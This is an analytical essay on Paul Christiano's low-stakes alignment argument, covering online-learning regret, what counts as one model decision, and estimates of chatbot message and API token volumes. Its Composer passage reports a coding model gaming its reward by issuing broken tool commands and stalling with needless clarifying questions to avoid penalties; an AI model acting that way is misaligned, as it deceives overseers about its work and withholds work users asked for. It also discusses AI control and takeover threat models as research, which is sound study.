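# How many decisions one frontier AI model version makes before it is replaced, and what that means for low-stakes alignment

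## The low-stakes argument and the numbers it depends on

Low-stakes alignment is a simplified version of the AI alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described it in an April 2021 post called *Low-stakes alignment*. It assumes that no small number of the system's decisions matters much, so only its average behaviour over long periods counts. This assumption is more about the world than the AI. Christiano argues that, if it holds, developers with a good way to score decisions could let a system make mistakes, keep retraining it on what happened, and lose little overall.

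In the low-stakes argument, the total harm a system can do depends on how much one decision can matter, how many decisions the system makes altogether, and how many it makes before retraining corrects it. The last number is a problem for large commercial models because most companies do not retrain them while they are in use. They train a version, freeze it, and deploy it to very many people until a newer one replaces it.

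### Frozen versions

The behaviour of a language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on examples, score its outputs, and adjust the weights so that better-scoring outputs become more likely. They then stop adjusting the weights and release the model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, each release has an identifier, such as claude-opus-5, that always refers to the same weights. If Anthropic changes the weights, it releases the changed model under a new identifier. The company does alter the software around a released model, including its safety classifiers and the routing of requests, and this occasionally changes the observable behaviour a little.

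A model version is one such fixed set of weights, in use until another replaces it. Fixed weights help testers, who can examine the same model that users will get. They also mean that a deployed model does not learn from its users, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* treats as the defining feature of current practice. The developer may collect complaints and ratings and train the next version on them, but the current version will be as prone to a given mistake on its last day as on its first, unless somebody patches the software around it.

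Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day, training them on which suggestions people accept and reject. The company calls this approach unusual.

### Online learning and regret

Online learning is the branch of machine-learning theory that covers loops like Cursor's, in which the learner makes a decision, sees how it turned out, updates, and repeats. The term doesn't refer to the internet. Ordinary machine learning separates training from testing and usually assumes that the data in both come from the same source. Online learning combines the two phases and drops that assumption. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter, which has to label each email as it arrives while spammers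 are free to change their tactics in response.

If the data can be anything, a raw count of mistakes is a poor score, because some sequences are hard for every learner. So the theory uses regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision chosen in hindsight.

This example is adapted from a guessing game in Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*. Every morning a forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1 for the chance of rain. In the evening the outcome is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, and the forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The forecaster uses a crude method, announcing the average of all outcomes so far. On the first day there are no outcomes to average, and the forecaster announces 0, which is a poor guess.

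| Day | Outcome | Forecast | Forecaster's loss | Loss of always saying 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.694 | 0.640 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
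| Total | | | 3.102 | 1.600 |

It rained on eight of the ten days, so 0.8 was the best constant forecast, though nobody could have known that on day 1. The regret is 3.102 minus 1.600, or about 1.5. Most of it (1.28) came in the first three days, when the forecaster knew almost nothing. After that the two columns stay close.

Orabona proves that a forecaster who follows this method from an opening guess of 0.5 never has a regret above 4 + 4 ln T over T rounds. The proof covers every possible sequence, including one in which an opponent sees each forecast and then chooses the number that does the most damage. Over ten days the bound is useless, because it is about 13 and nobody can lose more than 10. Over a million days it is about 59, or 0.00006 a day.

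Regret usually grows faster than it does in the rain game, which is an easy case. A standard general method is online gradient descent, which adjusts the decision after each round in the direction that would have lowered that round's loss. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) states that this method has a regret of order √T over T rounds whenever the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the bottom. This growth is still slow. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total regret is ten times as large, and the regret per round falls to a tenth.

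All such results need a limit on the loss in any one round. Hazan explains that if an opponent could set losses of any size, a huge loss in round 1 followed by ever smaller ones would leave the learner no chance to recover.

### Christiano's condition

Christiano's post makes the same limit on the loss from one round its main assumption about the world. He informally calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. This is a strong assumption, which requires, for instance, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training process or seize resources from humans. If a system tried, people would keep collecting data and training the system on it, and its behaviour would change before anything irreversible happened.

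Christiano's earlier essay on Arbital, *Online guarantees and AI control*, shows why a guarantee about total performance is not enough without something like the low-stakes condition. Suppose a predictor is guaranteed to do as well as a human over a long sequence of predictions, and is far better than any human at predicting some trivial detail. It could gain a point each time it predicts that detail correctly, and lose a point by giving a completely wrong answer each time somebody relies on it for an important decision. Its total score would still match the human's, so it would meet the guarantee while spoiling every important decision. The guarantee does not exclude this behavior, though Christiano thought it very unnatural. The low-stakes condition avoids the problem by assuming that there is no small set of important decisions to spoil.

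Christiano splits alignment roughly into low-stakes problems and the handling of catastrophes, and he does not claim that the low-stakes condition describes all AI use. He starts with low stakes because he can define them. In the discussion under the post, he agreed that part of the condition's appeal is that it restricts the problem and not the solution. Someone who assumed outright that "the AI is trying to do the right thing" could be assuming the very thing that needs to be solved. An assumption about how much damage the AI's surroundings allow is harder to misuse in this way.

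Developers can also try to make the low-stakes condition true. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company might argue that a research agent is safe to use internally. The agent works for a fixed period, say 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then wipes the data centre. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think stakes could plausibly be low in this setup, but probably not for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

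### The formal version

The AI receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. Each output is one decision, and T is the number of decisions over the whole period. The argument also depends on three other definitions.

U[t](y) is the expected utility, or value to people, if someone steps in and makes the AI give the output y at step t, and the AI is then aligned at every later step. This is a slightly odd quantity, and the oddness is useful. Because everything afterwards goes well by stipulation, any difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) comes from that single output and its lasting effects. (Christiano has the AI act at random now and then, so that the expectation makes sense even for outputs it would seldom choose.)

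The stakes, ρ, are an upper bound on U[t](y) − U[t](y′) for any step t and any two possible outputs y and y′. ρ is therefore at least as large as the gap between the best and worst possible outputs at any step, however unlikely the worst one is. If a single output could lead to a permanent loss of human control, ρ would be enormous, even if the other outputs were good on average.

The latency, k, is the delay in learning. Developers can train the AI on all the data up to step t before it makes the decision at step t + k. With k = 1, the AI has learned from every earlier decision before it makes the next.

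The goal is then a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". Regret here is the shortfall against the aligned model, rather than against the constant 0.8 as in the rain table.

### From a long history to single steps

A theory of forecasting games does not obviously apply to an AI whose outputs change the world it later acts in. Christiano applies it by replacing an aligned model's decisions with the real model's, one at a time. Let V_k be the value of a run in which the real model makes the first k of T decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. The total loss is V₀ − V_T, which equals (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T). The two runs in each term V_{t−1} − V_t differ only in who makes decision t. By definition, that term equals U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y*[t] is what the aligned model would have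 done at that step.

So the history breaks into T single-step losses, each at most ρ, which is the form that online learning handles. Suppose each decision can cost at most a dollar and the AI makes a million of them. Without learning, the loss could reach a million dollars. With k = 1 and regret of order √T, it is about a thousand dollars, up to a constant factor.

To derive the √T bound, Christiano assumes developers can compute U[t](y) exactly, or at least have a training signal that is correct on average. They then train with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. If the loss were convex and the aligned model stayed the same throughout, the bound would follow from the theory.

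Neither of those holds for a real language model, as Christiano acknowledges. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so no comparable theorem is available. He replies that poor optimisation hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find than the unaligned one, which is roughly what the regret bound needs. He presents this as a heuristic argument. A commenter objected that the comparison should perhaps be with whatever people would use if they did not deploy the AI, including human workers, which could well do better than the best model training can find.

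### What the condition removes and what it leaves

Much of the worry about AI systems concerns inputs that change after training. A model that behaves well on everything its developers tried may behave badly when it meets something new. An ordinary train-then-test guarantee doesn't help here, because it applies only when new cases come from the same source as the training cases. The Arbital essay calls such a guarantee more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic setting. An online guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs. When the inputs change, the system does badly until retraining on the new inputs corrects it, and the low stakes keep the harm in the meantime small, so nobody has to foresee the tricky cases.

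That leaves the objective, the score that training pushes the model to increase. Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer alignment (finding a good objective) and inner alignment (getting a model that robustly pursues it), and Christiano claims that low stakes isolate outer alignment. One commenter objected that the scoring method still has to generalise correctly to new situations, even though the model no longer does.

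Cursor's experience with a second model, a coding agent called Composer, illustrates the remaining problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training loop that turns users' reactions into rewards and lets Cursor release a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the team discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a broken command never received a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The team noticed both behaviors and changed the reward. Fast retraining had moved Composer towards what the reward measured, which was not quite what users wanted.

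Buhl and colleagues add a term to the formula for errors caused by an imperfect objective. If a well-trained system still makes such errors in a fraction ε′ of cases, the total loss becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The new term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision does not shrink. In the million-dollar example, an ε′ of 0.01 adds $10,000 to the $1,000 lost through learning. Christiano does not consider a low-stakes world safe when the objective is bad, because things can deteriorate through many small steps that people fail to understand.

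### The latency of a frozen model

For simplicity, Christiano works through the argument with k = 1, and he thinks k above 1 is "basically the same". That is reasonable in a post about which problem to work on first, but delay does increase regret. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay multiplies the regret when the data may be adversarial and only adds to it when the data come from a fixed random source.

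He also says the bound is meaningful only when ρk, which he describes as all the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake. If one decision can cost a dollar and a system makes a thousand decisions before any correction, a thousand dollars are at risk at any time, and whether that is small depends on what the whole enterprise is worth.

The rain forecaster example illustrates k. Suppose the forecaster records the outcome each day but can't change the forecast until day 11. The forecaster then says 0 every morning, loses 1 on each of the eight rainy days, and ends with a regret of 6.4, compared with 1.5 for the daily learner.

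A frozen model version is in the same position. Suppose one version makes N decisions before it is replaced. Even if its training data run right up to release, its last decision comes N steps after the newest data it learned from, so k is at least N. In practice training data stop some time before release, which makes k larger. Over M successive versions, the total T is M times N.

Christiano's k measures latency in decisions rather than days, so two models on the same release schedule can have very different latencies if one has far more users. Even a model that is replaced often may have a large k. If Cursor replaced Tab four times a day, each version would still handle about 100 million requests. The largest general-purpose models serve more kinds of work than Tab does, and their developers leave them unchanged for months, so their k may be larger still.

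## What counts as one decision

The latency k, and therefore N, depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act, writes 12,000 tokens in an afternoon, uses them to run forty commands, and finishes one job. We could count that as 12,000 decisions, forty, or one. Christiano's formal version leaves the choice open, since an output y[t] could be a single word or a month of work. But any unit has to fit the definition of U[t](y), in which someone intervenes on one output and the AI is aligned at every later step.

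### Stepping in on a token, a reply or a whole version

If a chatbot answering a question about a drug dose is forced to write 50 milligrams where 5 is right, the harm is slight, because every later token is aligned and the next sentence can correct the error. Most tokens are like this. But if the forced token is the last one in the message, or completes a command that a computer then runs, no later token can correct it in time. Because ρ is a worst case, the cap for one token is roughly as high as the cap for a whole reply, and it is multiplied by the number of tokens, which is hundreds of times the number of replies.

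If one decision is one reply, someone replaces a single message with a bad one, and an aligned model writes the rest of the conversation. The damage then depends on what the user does after reading the bad message. The model can point out the mistake if the user writes back, but not if they close the window and take the pills it recommended.

Agent actions work in much the same way. An aligned system that takes over after one bad action can restore a deleted file from a backup or send an apology for a bad email. The stakes of an action are the harm that remains after the best available repair.

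An agent session is the whole run of actions on one job. If the session is the unit, the bad system takes all forty actions before the aligned one arrives, so repairs start late. Sessions are also hard to delimit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company has no reliable way to join separate requests from its customers' software into sessions, so its researchers studied 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool). They could follow work from start to finish only in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. There the median turn, the stretch between the agent starting and stopping, took about 45 seconds, while at one point the longest turn in a thousand took over 45 minutes. Researchers do count sessions where they can see them, and another Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But a unit that varies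 this much in length is poor for estimating stakes.

The largest unit that could count as one decision is the release of a version. Intervening on that decision means choosing which model serves everybody until the next release, with aligned versions afterwards. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, offers a precedent. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) treat a batch of runs under one fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a single round of online learning. On this count, an AI developer makes only M decisions, each with enormous stakes. That describes training well, but it leaves out what the developer can do between releases, such as patching the software around the model or withdrawing it.

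### Forty actions or one session

Suppose each of the forty actions in a session can lose at most one cent compared with what an aligned system would have done, so a session can lose at most 40 cents. If the agent completes 1,000 sessions before anyone retrains it, the most it can lose is $400, whether we count 40,000 actions at one cent each or 1,000 sessions at 40 cents each. In general, merging every g decisions into one multiplies ρ by g and divides k by g, so ρk does not change.

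This follows from Christiano's chain of mixed runs. When the real model makes all forty decisions, the session loses V₀ − V₄₀. Counted as separate actions, the losses are (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V₃₉ − V₄₀), which add up to the same number, as do the losses from five groups of eight. Describing a system's work in smaller pieces therefore does not make the system safer. A developer who reports that each action risks only a cent also has to report how many actions come before a correction.

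Merging forty actions into one also divides T by forty, so the regret formula ρk√T falls by a factor of √40, about 6.3, although the agent is the same. This happens because the formula is loose when k is large. If k copies of the learner take turns, so that each gets its feedback before it decides again, the bound is of order ρ√(kT), and the changes in ρ, k and T cancel.

### When the harms do not simply add

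Grouping steps into decisions differently doesn't change the actual loss, but it can change the number of decisions times the cap ρ, because ρ is the worst case for any one step and some steps matter far more than others.

Suppose the agent is organising an event. Its first action books a non-refundable venue, and the other thirty-nine make arrangements for that venue. If the venue is wrong, an aligned system that takes over at the second action is stuck with it. Say the whole loss is again 40 cents. The first action now accounts for all of it, so the cap per action is 40 cents, and forty actions come to $16. The loss from the session still can't exceed 40 cents, so counting each action as a decision overstates the risk by a factor of forty.

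Ross and colleagues use a quantity u, very close to ρ, for how much worse one action can leave things if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that the learner's extra cost is at most u times the number of steps times its error rate. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the guarantee is no better than for a program that studied the expert's behaviour in advance. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) calls the same idea recoverability. When a bad action is recoverable, the loss of a learner that can keep consulting the expert grows with the length of the task rather than its square.

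Compounding causes an error in the other direction. After one mistake, a system may face a situation unlike any in its training and then make more mistakes. Suppose it errs once in a thousand actions in normal situations. If mistakes stayed separate, a session of forty actions would contain 0.04 mistakes on average. If the first mistake makes every later action a mistake too, the average is about 0.8, twenty times as many. (The general limit that Ross and colleagues give, the error rate times the square of the number of steps, is 1.6 here.) The formal definition assigns the later mistakes to the later steps, since an aligned system would not have made them, and the cap on each step still holds. But anyone who had measured the error rate only in normal situations would greatly underestimate the harm. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge a related limitation in their study of tool calls. They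 had to look at actions in isolation and could not see how they combined into longer sequences.

*low vs high stakes alignment*, a short informal note on Christiano's argument, describes a more extreme case, in which a large harm has 100 preconditions. None of them does any damage alone, but meeting all of them causes a catastrophe. The note suggests either counting each precondition as a harm or calling the situation high-stakes, without choosing between them. By the formal definition it is high-stakes. The first 99 steps lose no value, because an aligned system would never take the hundredth. The hundredth step, taken with the other 99 in place, causes the entire loss, so ρ has to be large enough to cover it. Counting each precondition as a harm makes more sense if the missing ones might come about anyway, by accident or through some other system. Then every step adds some risk, and the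 harm is again spread over many decisions.

### Four awkward cases

In October 2026, OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available to developers. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents it as a tool for the "many small decisions" that applications and agents make. A single request can carry up to 400 questions, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). For each question, the model estimates the probability that something is true, picks from a list of options, or gives a score.

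Whether a request with 400 questions counts as one decision or 400 depends on what the answers set off. Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]*, sends in one customer's complaint about a cracked screen and asks three questions: whether the customer wants a refund, what kind of problem it is, and how severe it is. All three answers affect how the same complaint is handled, so the harms from getting them wrong overlap, and it is fair to count them as one decision. Another developer might submit a contract with 400 clauses and act separately on the answer about each. It then makes sense to intervene on a single answer, particularly if no answer influences another. The answers from Jev, a similar model from the company TypeSafe AI, seem to be independent in this way, since Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, reports that it evaluates its questions in parallel.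 The simplest approach is to count the request once and give it the stakes of everything its answers set off. Counting the contract request once at the stakes of a single answer could understate the harm by a factor of 400.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses the Decisions API to score the risk of an agent's commands before the agent runs them. Damage occurs only if the agent writes a bad command and the checker lets it through, so this is like the case of the 100 preconditions, but with two. Most of the stakes fall on the checker's score because it comes last.

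An agent may also start other agents, and OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) includes this kind of orchestration among its controls for developers. Starting a helper is one action. If the helper runs on the same model version, its outputs are later steps and therefore aligned by stipulation, so a bad instruction does limited harm because the helper would question or refuse it. The helper's own actions count separately. If the helper runs on a different model, the stipulation may not cover it, and the instruction that started it can have much larger stakes.

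Suppose a million people receive the same bad reply and it costs each of them a cent. That is a million one-cent decisions if the model wrote the reply afresh each time, but one $10,000 decision if it wrote the reply once and a website showed it to everyone. The total cost is the same, but a developer's options differ. A model that retrained continuously could stop giving the bad reply after the first few thousand complaints, but retraining would not help once everyone had read the page. A frozen version loses most of this ability to stop a bad reply early.

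A model may write a 2,000-line program that does nothing until someone runs it, perhaps months later and then every night. The program is one output, and its stakes depend on what happens before it runs. If the same model reviews and tests the code, those later steps are aligned and would probably catch a fault. If a person copies the file straight onto a server, the stakes include everything the program goes on to do. The harm may also appear too late to use in training. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute U[t](y) exactly when the right choice depends on facts that take years to emerge, and settles for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation. When an agent writes a short program that calls its tools forty times, that is also one action, with forty times the stakes of a single call, because the model makes no further choices while the program runs.

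### A reply in chat, an action for agents

From here on, a decision is one reply when a model is chatting with a person, and one action when it is working as an agent. Each ends when the output leaves the model and someone or something can act on it. That is also the earliest point at which an aligned successor could learn of any damage and start to repair it. People can make a reasonable guess at how much harm a wrong email might do, but this is hard for a wrong token. Replies and actions are also easier to count than sessions, because AI companies publish figures on messages and tool use, while the boundaries of a session depend on the product.

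If each action counts as a decision, an agent's decisions can far outnumber the messages people send to it, because it may take many actions for each prompt. But nobody can judge an action's stakes from the action alone. Deleting a folder may be harmless while a backup exists and ruinous after the agent has deleted the backup.

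## How many chat messages are sent each day

A chatbot normally writes one reply to each message it receives, so the number of messages people send is a reasonable estimate of the number of decisions a model makes in chat. It undercounts when someone asks for a second attempt and gets two replies to one message, or requests a research report that may take dozens of actions before any reply appears. AI companies publish little data that would give a closer estimate, and even message counts are scarce. Most of the published counts are for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

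### The counts from 2025

In July 2025 the news site Axios reported that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts (messages from users) a day. More than 330 million of them came from the United States, according to TechRound. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the numbers to The Verge.

A fuller account, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), appeared that September. It reports that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. These figures cover only the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro) and count users' messages but not the chatbot's replies.

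*What ChatGPT Users Want* examines what people were writing about in a random sample of 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, all by logged-in adults. A language model sorted the messages, so no person had to read them. Practical guidance, information and writing help accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. The typical decision in chat is therefore a piece of advice or information for someone's private life.

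The two totals agree closely, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both came from OpenAI, and six of the seven researchers worked there.

These counts also go out of date quickly. TechSpot gives about 451 million messages a day for June 2024 and over 2.6 billion for June 2025, nearly six times as many. Feedough, a business website, gives 3 billion a day in August 2025 "across all products", which seems to cover more than the count for consumer plans. OpenAI seems to have published no newer total, and Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a running tracker, still lists 2.5 billion a day as the company's latest official figure.

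OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by how much their rank in messages per person changed between the first and second quarters of 2026, so OpenAI must have the current number of messages sent each day. But the article gives only ranks and shares, not totals.

### Scaling up by users

User counts are much easier to find. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly active user as someone who has sent at least one message in the past seven days. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) covers the count up to mid-2026. On 29 September, at OpenAI's developer conference, chief executive Sam Altman announced that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, 2026).

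| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | about 400 million | TNW |
| July 2025 | 700 million | Chatterji and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 800 million | TNW |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | TNW |
| July 2026 | about 1 billion | TNW |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Rocha |

July 2025 is the only month in the table with a matching message count. That month, 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If 1.2 billion people each send 26, the total is about 31 billion a week, or 4.4 billion a day. That is roughly 51,000 a second. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the rate at 29,000 a second for the middle of 2025.

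The estimate of 4.4 billion messages a day depends on using user and message counts from the same month. Several news reports in July 2025 combined figures from different months. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT answers 2.5bn user prompts every day* (2025), for example, paired the new prompt count with March's figure of 500 million weekly users. Those two figures give 35 messages per user per week, and scaling from that rate would put today's traffic at 6 billion a day.

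Usage also varies widely around the average of 26. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question in a week and someone who talks to it all day each count as one weekly user.

### Do people still send 26 messages a week?

The estimate assumes that use per person has not changed since July 2025. There is evidence on both sides.

The 2025 data give some support for a constant rate of messages per user as a starting point. Much of the growth in messages at that time came from new accounts, according to TechSpot. Long-standing users often sent about the same number of messages a day for long periods, then sent more after OpenAI released a new feature or upgrade. OpenAI has released a lot since July 2025, so the rate has probably risen in steps.

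OpenAI's adoption data seem to show a rise, with people sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The company took a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them to the end of May. Only accounts opened in roughly the first six weeks of that period were old enough to have a six-month figure.

Still, the average over all accounts can stay flat while each account sends more messages over time, because new, less active accounts keep arriving. ChatGPT took nine months to grow from 800 million to about 1 billion weekly users, then grew to 1.2 billion in the two months or so before Altman's announcement. A 50% rise in messages per account over six months implies that new users send two-thirds as many messages as established ones. If the latest 200 million users are all new and the other billion still send 26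 messages a week each, the total is 4.2 billion a day instead of 4.4 billion, a difference too small to matter here.

Competition could also lower ChatGPT's message count. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the measurement company Comscore on the prompts that Americans send to seven AI assistants. ChatGPT's share of these prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June. If the total number of American prompts had stayed flat, ChatGPT would have lost 29% of its American traffic in five months. The total would have had to grow by 40% to keep ChatGPT's traffic level, and Comscore's shares do not show whether it did. Even a 29% loss would lower ChatGPT's world total by less than 4%, because the United States supplied only about 13% of its prompts in 2025.

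People who try a rival do not seem to abandon ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* cites data from Sensor Tower, a measurement company, showing that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 spent 5% less time on ChatGPT in the following month.

If use per person has not changed since July 2025, ChatGPT now receives about 4.4 billion messages a day. The count would be about 3.5 billion if use per person has fallen by a fifth, and 6.6 billion if it has risen by half. The evidence favours a rise over a fall, so 4.4 billion is more likely to be too low than too high. A 50% error in the daily count is small compared with the uncertainty about how much harm one bad reply can do.

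### Gemini, Claude and other assistants

N covers a single company's model, so it excludes messages to rival chatbots. Comparing ChatGPT with its rivals still helps check whether it is the right service to start from.

Google's Gemini app is the nearest to ChatGPT in size. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October 2026 that the app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is a weekly count, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Someone who opens an app once in a month counts as a monthly user, but as a weekly user in only one week out of four. As Rijo points out, Alphabet's results included no figure for daily use, so the number of messages cannot be calculated directly from them.

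Comscore reported that Gemini had 30% of the American prompts in its comparison in June 2026, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT had 50%. If that ratio between Gemini and ChatGPT held worldwide, Gemini would receive about 2.6 billion messages a day. This estimate is reliable only to the order of magnitude, because Americans may not be typical, the shares are three months older than the figure of 1.2 billion users, and Comscore published neither the size of its panels nor a margin of error.

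Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is a far smaller consumer product than ChatGPT. PYMNTS gives it 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, up about 640% in a year. If each user sent 26 messages a week, as ChatGPT users do, they would send about 200 million messages a day. The number could well be higher by now, since Claude is growing quickly. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that visits to Claude rose by 540%, and that 45% of new users were still using it after six months, up from 25%. But the number of messages per visit varies, so web traffic indicates the direction of change but not the number of messages.

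The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the number of users of Meta's assistant with those of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and older social networks, counting from the day each one launched. Meta builds its assistant into apps that people already open for other reasons, so someone who taps it by accident while searching for a friend may count as a user. This makes the number of users an especially poor guide to the number of messages.

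Comscore's American shares can't be used to estimate traffic for the large Chinese services, because their main market is China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Including these services would put the world total for chat well above 4.4 billion messages a day. For estimating the traffic of one version of one model, ChatGPT's traffic is a better starting point than the world total.

### What the message counts leave out

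Messages that people type into a chatbot are only part of what a model does, and the consumer figures leave out business accounts. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI said its models reached more than two million businesses and more than one billion active users, according to CTV News. Altman's 1.2 billion may include employees who use ChatGPT through their company. If so, the estimate counts them at 26 messages a week like everyone else, although people who use a chatbot for their job may send many more.

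Other companies also build AI models into their own software through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A customer who complains to a shop's website may get an answer from a frontier model they have never heard of, and nobody counts this as a chat message. Rijo puts Anthropic's API unit at about 45% of the company's revenue. Cursor's Tab handles about a tenth as many such requests each day as ChatGPT's estimated number of messages, though Tab's users never write to it. Companies tend to report API traffic in tokens, which don't directly measure the number of requests.

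AI answers in web search may outnumber chat messages. Google receives around 5 trillion searches a year, according to TechRound, or about 14 billion a day, and it now puts AI-written answers into its results. If a model wrote a new answer for one search in five, it would produce about 2.7 billion a day, more than the number of prompts ChatGPT received per day in July 2025. If Google reused stored answers for identical searches, the model would make fewer decisions, each with higher stakes.

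The companies also use their own models. When an engineer at OpenAI has an agent test code overnight, the agent's actions are decisions by a model version, but they aren't part of any consumer plan. The same is true when a model grades another model's answers during training.

Message counts work least well for agents, which can do a lot of work after a single request. OpenAI's Dots, which the company presented on the same day as the figure of 1.2 billion users, are assistants that run on the model GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own computer in a data centre and its own browser, and works around the clock, even when its owner is not watching. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese round-up of the event, gives the example of somebody who is preparing a product launch when a competitor releases something similar in the evening. The owner phones the Dot and asks it to rethink the positioning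 and change the launch materials, and the new plan and materials are ready by the next morning. After that one call, the assistant might have read dozens of web pages and edited a folder full of documents.

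## How many requests and agent actions the token figures imply

AI companies mostly report API traffic in tokens, so one way to estimate the number of requests is to divide by the average number of tokens per request, but plausible averages differ by a factor of five or more. For agents, another way is to multiply the number of people who use them by the number of actions that follow each prompt.

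### Token totals since October 2025

In October 2025, Google reported that its own models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through "direct API use by our customers". Google's *Q4 earnings call* put the rate at over 10 billion in February 2026. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a rate of about 22 billion, up from 16 billion a quarter before (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Rijo reported a rate of nearly 32 billion by 28 October, more than four times that of a year earlier.

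OpenAI's API started from about the same level. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference in October 2025, and The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the company announced more than 15 billion on 31 March 2026. If OpenAI's rate has also doubled since the first quarter of 2026, as Google's has, it is now about 30 billion.

The last two columns of the table convert each total into requests, using two guesses at the average size of a request.

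| Date | Company | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day | Requests per day at 20,000 tokens | Requests per day at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | 6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 430 million | 86 million |
| October 2025 | Google | 7 billion | 10.1 trillion | 500 million | 100 million |
| February 2026 | Google | 10 billion | 14.4 trillion | 720 million | 140 million |
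| March 2026 | OpenAI | 15 billion | 21.6 trillion | 1.1 billion | 220 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | Google | 16 billion | 23.0 trillion | 1.2 billion | 230 million |
| July 2026 | Google | 22 billion | 31.7 trillion | 1.6 billion | 320 million |
| October 2026 | Google | 32 billion | 46.1 trillion | 2.3 billion | 460 million |

Google also gives a much larger total for all its products, which reached 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The API, at 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute, would have handled between 0.7 and 1 quadrillion of them, or roughly a quarter. Most of the rest presumably came from AI answers in Search, the Gemini app and Google's other software.

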